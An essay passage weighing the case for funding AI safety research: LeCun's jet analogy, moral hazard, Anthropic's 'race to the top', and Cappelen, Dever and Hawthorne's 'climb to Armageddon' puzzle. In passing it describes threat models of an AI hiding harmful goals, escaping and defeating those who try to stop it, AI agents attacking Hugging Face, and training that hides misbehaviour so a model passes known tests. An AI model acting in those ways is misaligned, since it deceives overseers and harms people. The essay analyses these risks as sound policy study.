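The best argument for a safety share of zero works even if the risk is above zero. Yann LeCun has compared regulating superhuman AI now to regulating transatlantic jets in 1925. Nobody could have made those jets safe before anyone knew how to build them, and manufacturers later had good reason to make them reliable because few passengers would board a plane that often crashed. Similarly, customers won't pay for an AI assistant that ignores instructions, so developers will have to solve the problem of control to sell their products, and a separate research budget would add nothing.

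Sceptics can also list the steps that must all happen before a catastrophe. For example, developers must build a far more capable system, it must acquire harmful goals, those goals must go unnoticed, the system must escape, and it must defeat everyone who tries to stop it. If each of the five steps has a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of catastrophe is 0.03%. That is a tenth of what the director needs to justify her first million, so she should spend nothing. But if each step has a 40% chance, the probability is 1% and she should fund the research. Few people could defend 20% over 40% for steps like these, so the list is little help in deciding whether to fund the research.

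The comparison with jets is somewhat weaker now that AI agents have attacked Hugging Face, because researchers no longer have to imagine the systems they want to control. Developers did respond to the attack, as LeCun's argument implies they would, but companies have much weaker commercial reasons to prevent a catastrophe than to fix faults that customers notice.

### Moral hazard

In insurance, moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will pay for the loss. Safety research doesn't compensate anyone for losses, but a company that thinks the research has made its systems safer may release them sooner or give them more power.

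Suppose research halves the risk of each of a company's releases from 1% to 0.5%. If the company then makes three releases instead of one, the total risk rises to about 1.5%. The research raises the total risk only if the company more than doubles its releases. But if the research only appears to make releases safer, even one extra release raises the total risk.

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, and that this cancelled the benefit. Later studies have mostly found a smaller response. An AI company may respond more strongly to safety improvements than drivers do, because drivers risk being hurt in their own crashes, while most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company.

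A safety budget can also help a company justify going ahead with AI development. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's good practices to compete for staff and customers. He concedes that this works best if Anthropic leads the field, and that leading also speeds the field up. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is therefore encouraging two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether an industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public.

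Nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced if Anthropic had never existed, so the size of this effect is unknown. The recent training delay shows that a company's concern for safety can slow it down. Still, a regulator shouldn't let a company proceed just because it has spent 5% of its compute on safety. Amodei's proposals would partly avoid this problem, because authorities could block a model that failed to meet safety standards for its level of capability, however much the company had spent on safety.

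### A climb to Armageddon

Moral hazard occurs when protection leads people to take more risks. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety measures could increase the danger even without this response, just by working as intended.

They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher, so she will die instead of breaking a few bones. Nobody should give it to her. The version about AI has four premises:

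1. AI will certainly fail at some point, where a failure directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that people shouldn't make AI safer. They offer it as a puzzle, with plausible premises and a conclusion that is hard to believe, and consider three kinds of reply. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because a scalpel doesn't grow more dangerous over time, as the argument assumes AI does.

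Optimists reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. The three philosophers answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than destruction. Even if AI's ability to protect grew as fast as its ability to harm, one brief lapse in protection would be enough for a disaster. These are good reasons to expect a failure eventually, but they don't make one certain.

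A second reply is that looking only at the first failure is a mistake. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much larger, but you should obviously save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but they answer that AI may be different, because a larger disaster isn't certain to follow and a small one might frighten people into preventing it.

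Suppose safety research can prevent an AI failure that would kill 10,000 people, and that a later failure would kill 1 million.

| Chance of the later failure if the small one happens | Chance of the later failure if research averts the small one | Expected deaths if the small one happens | Expected deaths if research averts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 910,000 | 900,000 |
| 50% | 90% | 510,000 | 900,000 |
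| 90% | 50% | 910,000 | 500,000 |

Safety research makes things worse only in the middle row, where a small disaster does much more than the research to prevent a large one. That can happen. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, but it is one of the two reasons Amodei gives for wanting to slow down. However, researchers can also get warnings from tests, before thousands of people die. This concern applies most to work that removes visible misbehaviour but leaves its cause in place, such as training a model until it passes a known test. It hardly applies to work that uncovers hidden problems or makes companies report them.

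The last reply is to soften the fall, for example by putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues object that damage is harder to undo than to cause, just as a ripple in a pond is easy to make and very hard to remove. They add that such measures could make the time of failure less predictable, which matters if the damage grows steeply. If the damage equals the square of the number of years before failure, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. An equal chance of failure in year 1 or year 9 has the same average date but does 41 units on average. They accept that some measures, such as handles fixed to the rock, both prevent and soften a fall and could be worth having.

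The argument also weakens once AI can kill everyone. If a climber is already high enough to die from a fall, climbing higher can't make the fall deadlier, so chalk can only give her more time. Cappelen and colleagues accept this point about the climber, but they suggest that AI could do worse things than kill everyone.

Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. If it is still possible to stop building more powerful AI, someone who accepts all four premises has a much better reason to do that than to cut the safety budget and keep building.
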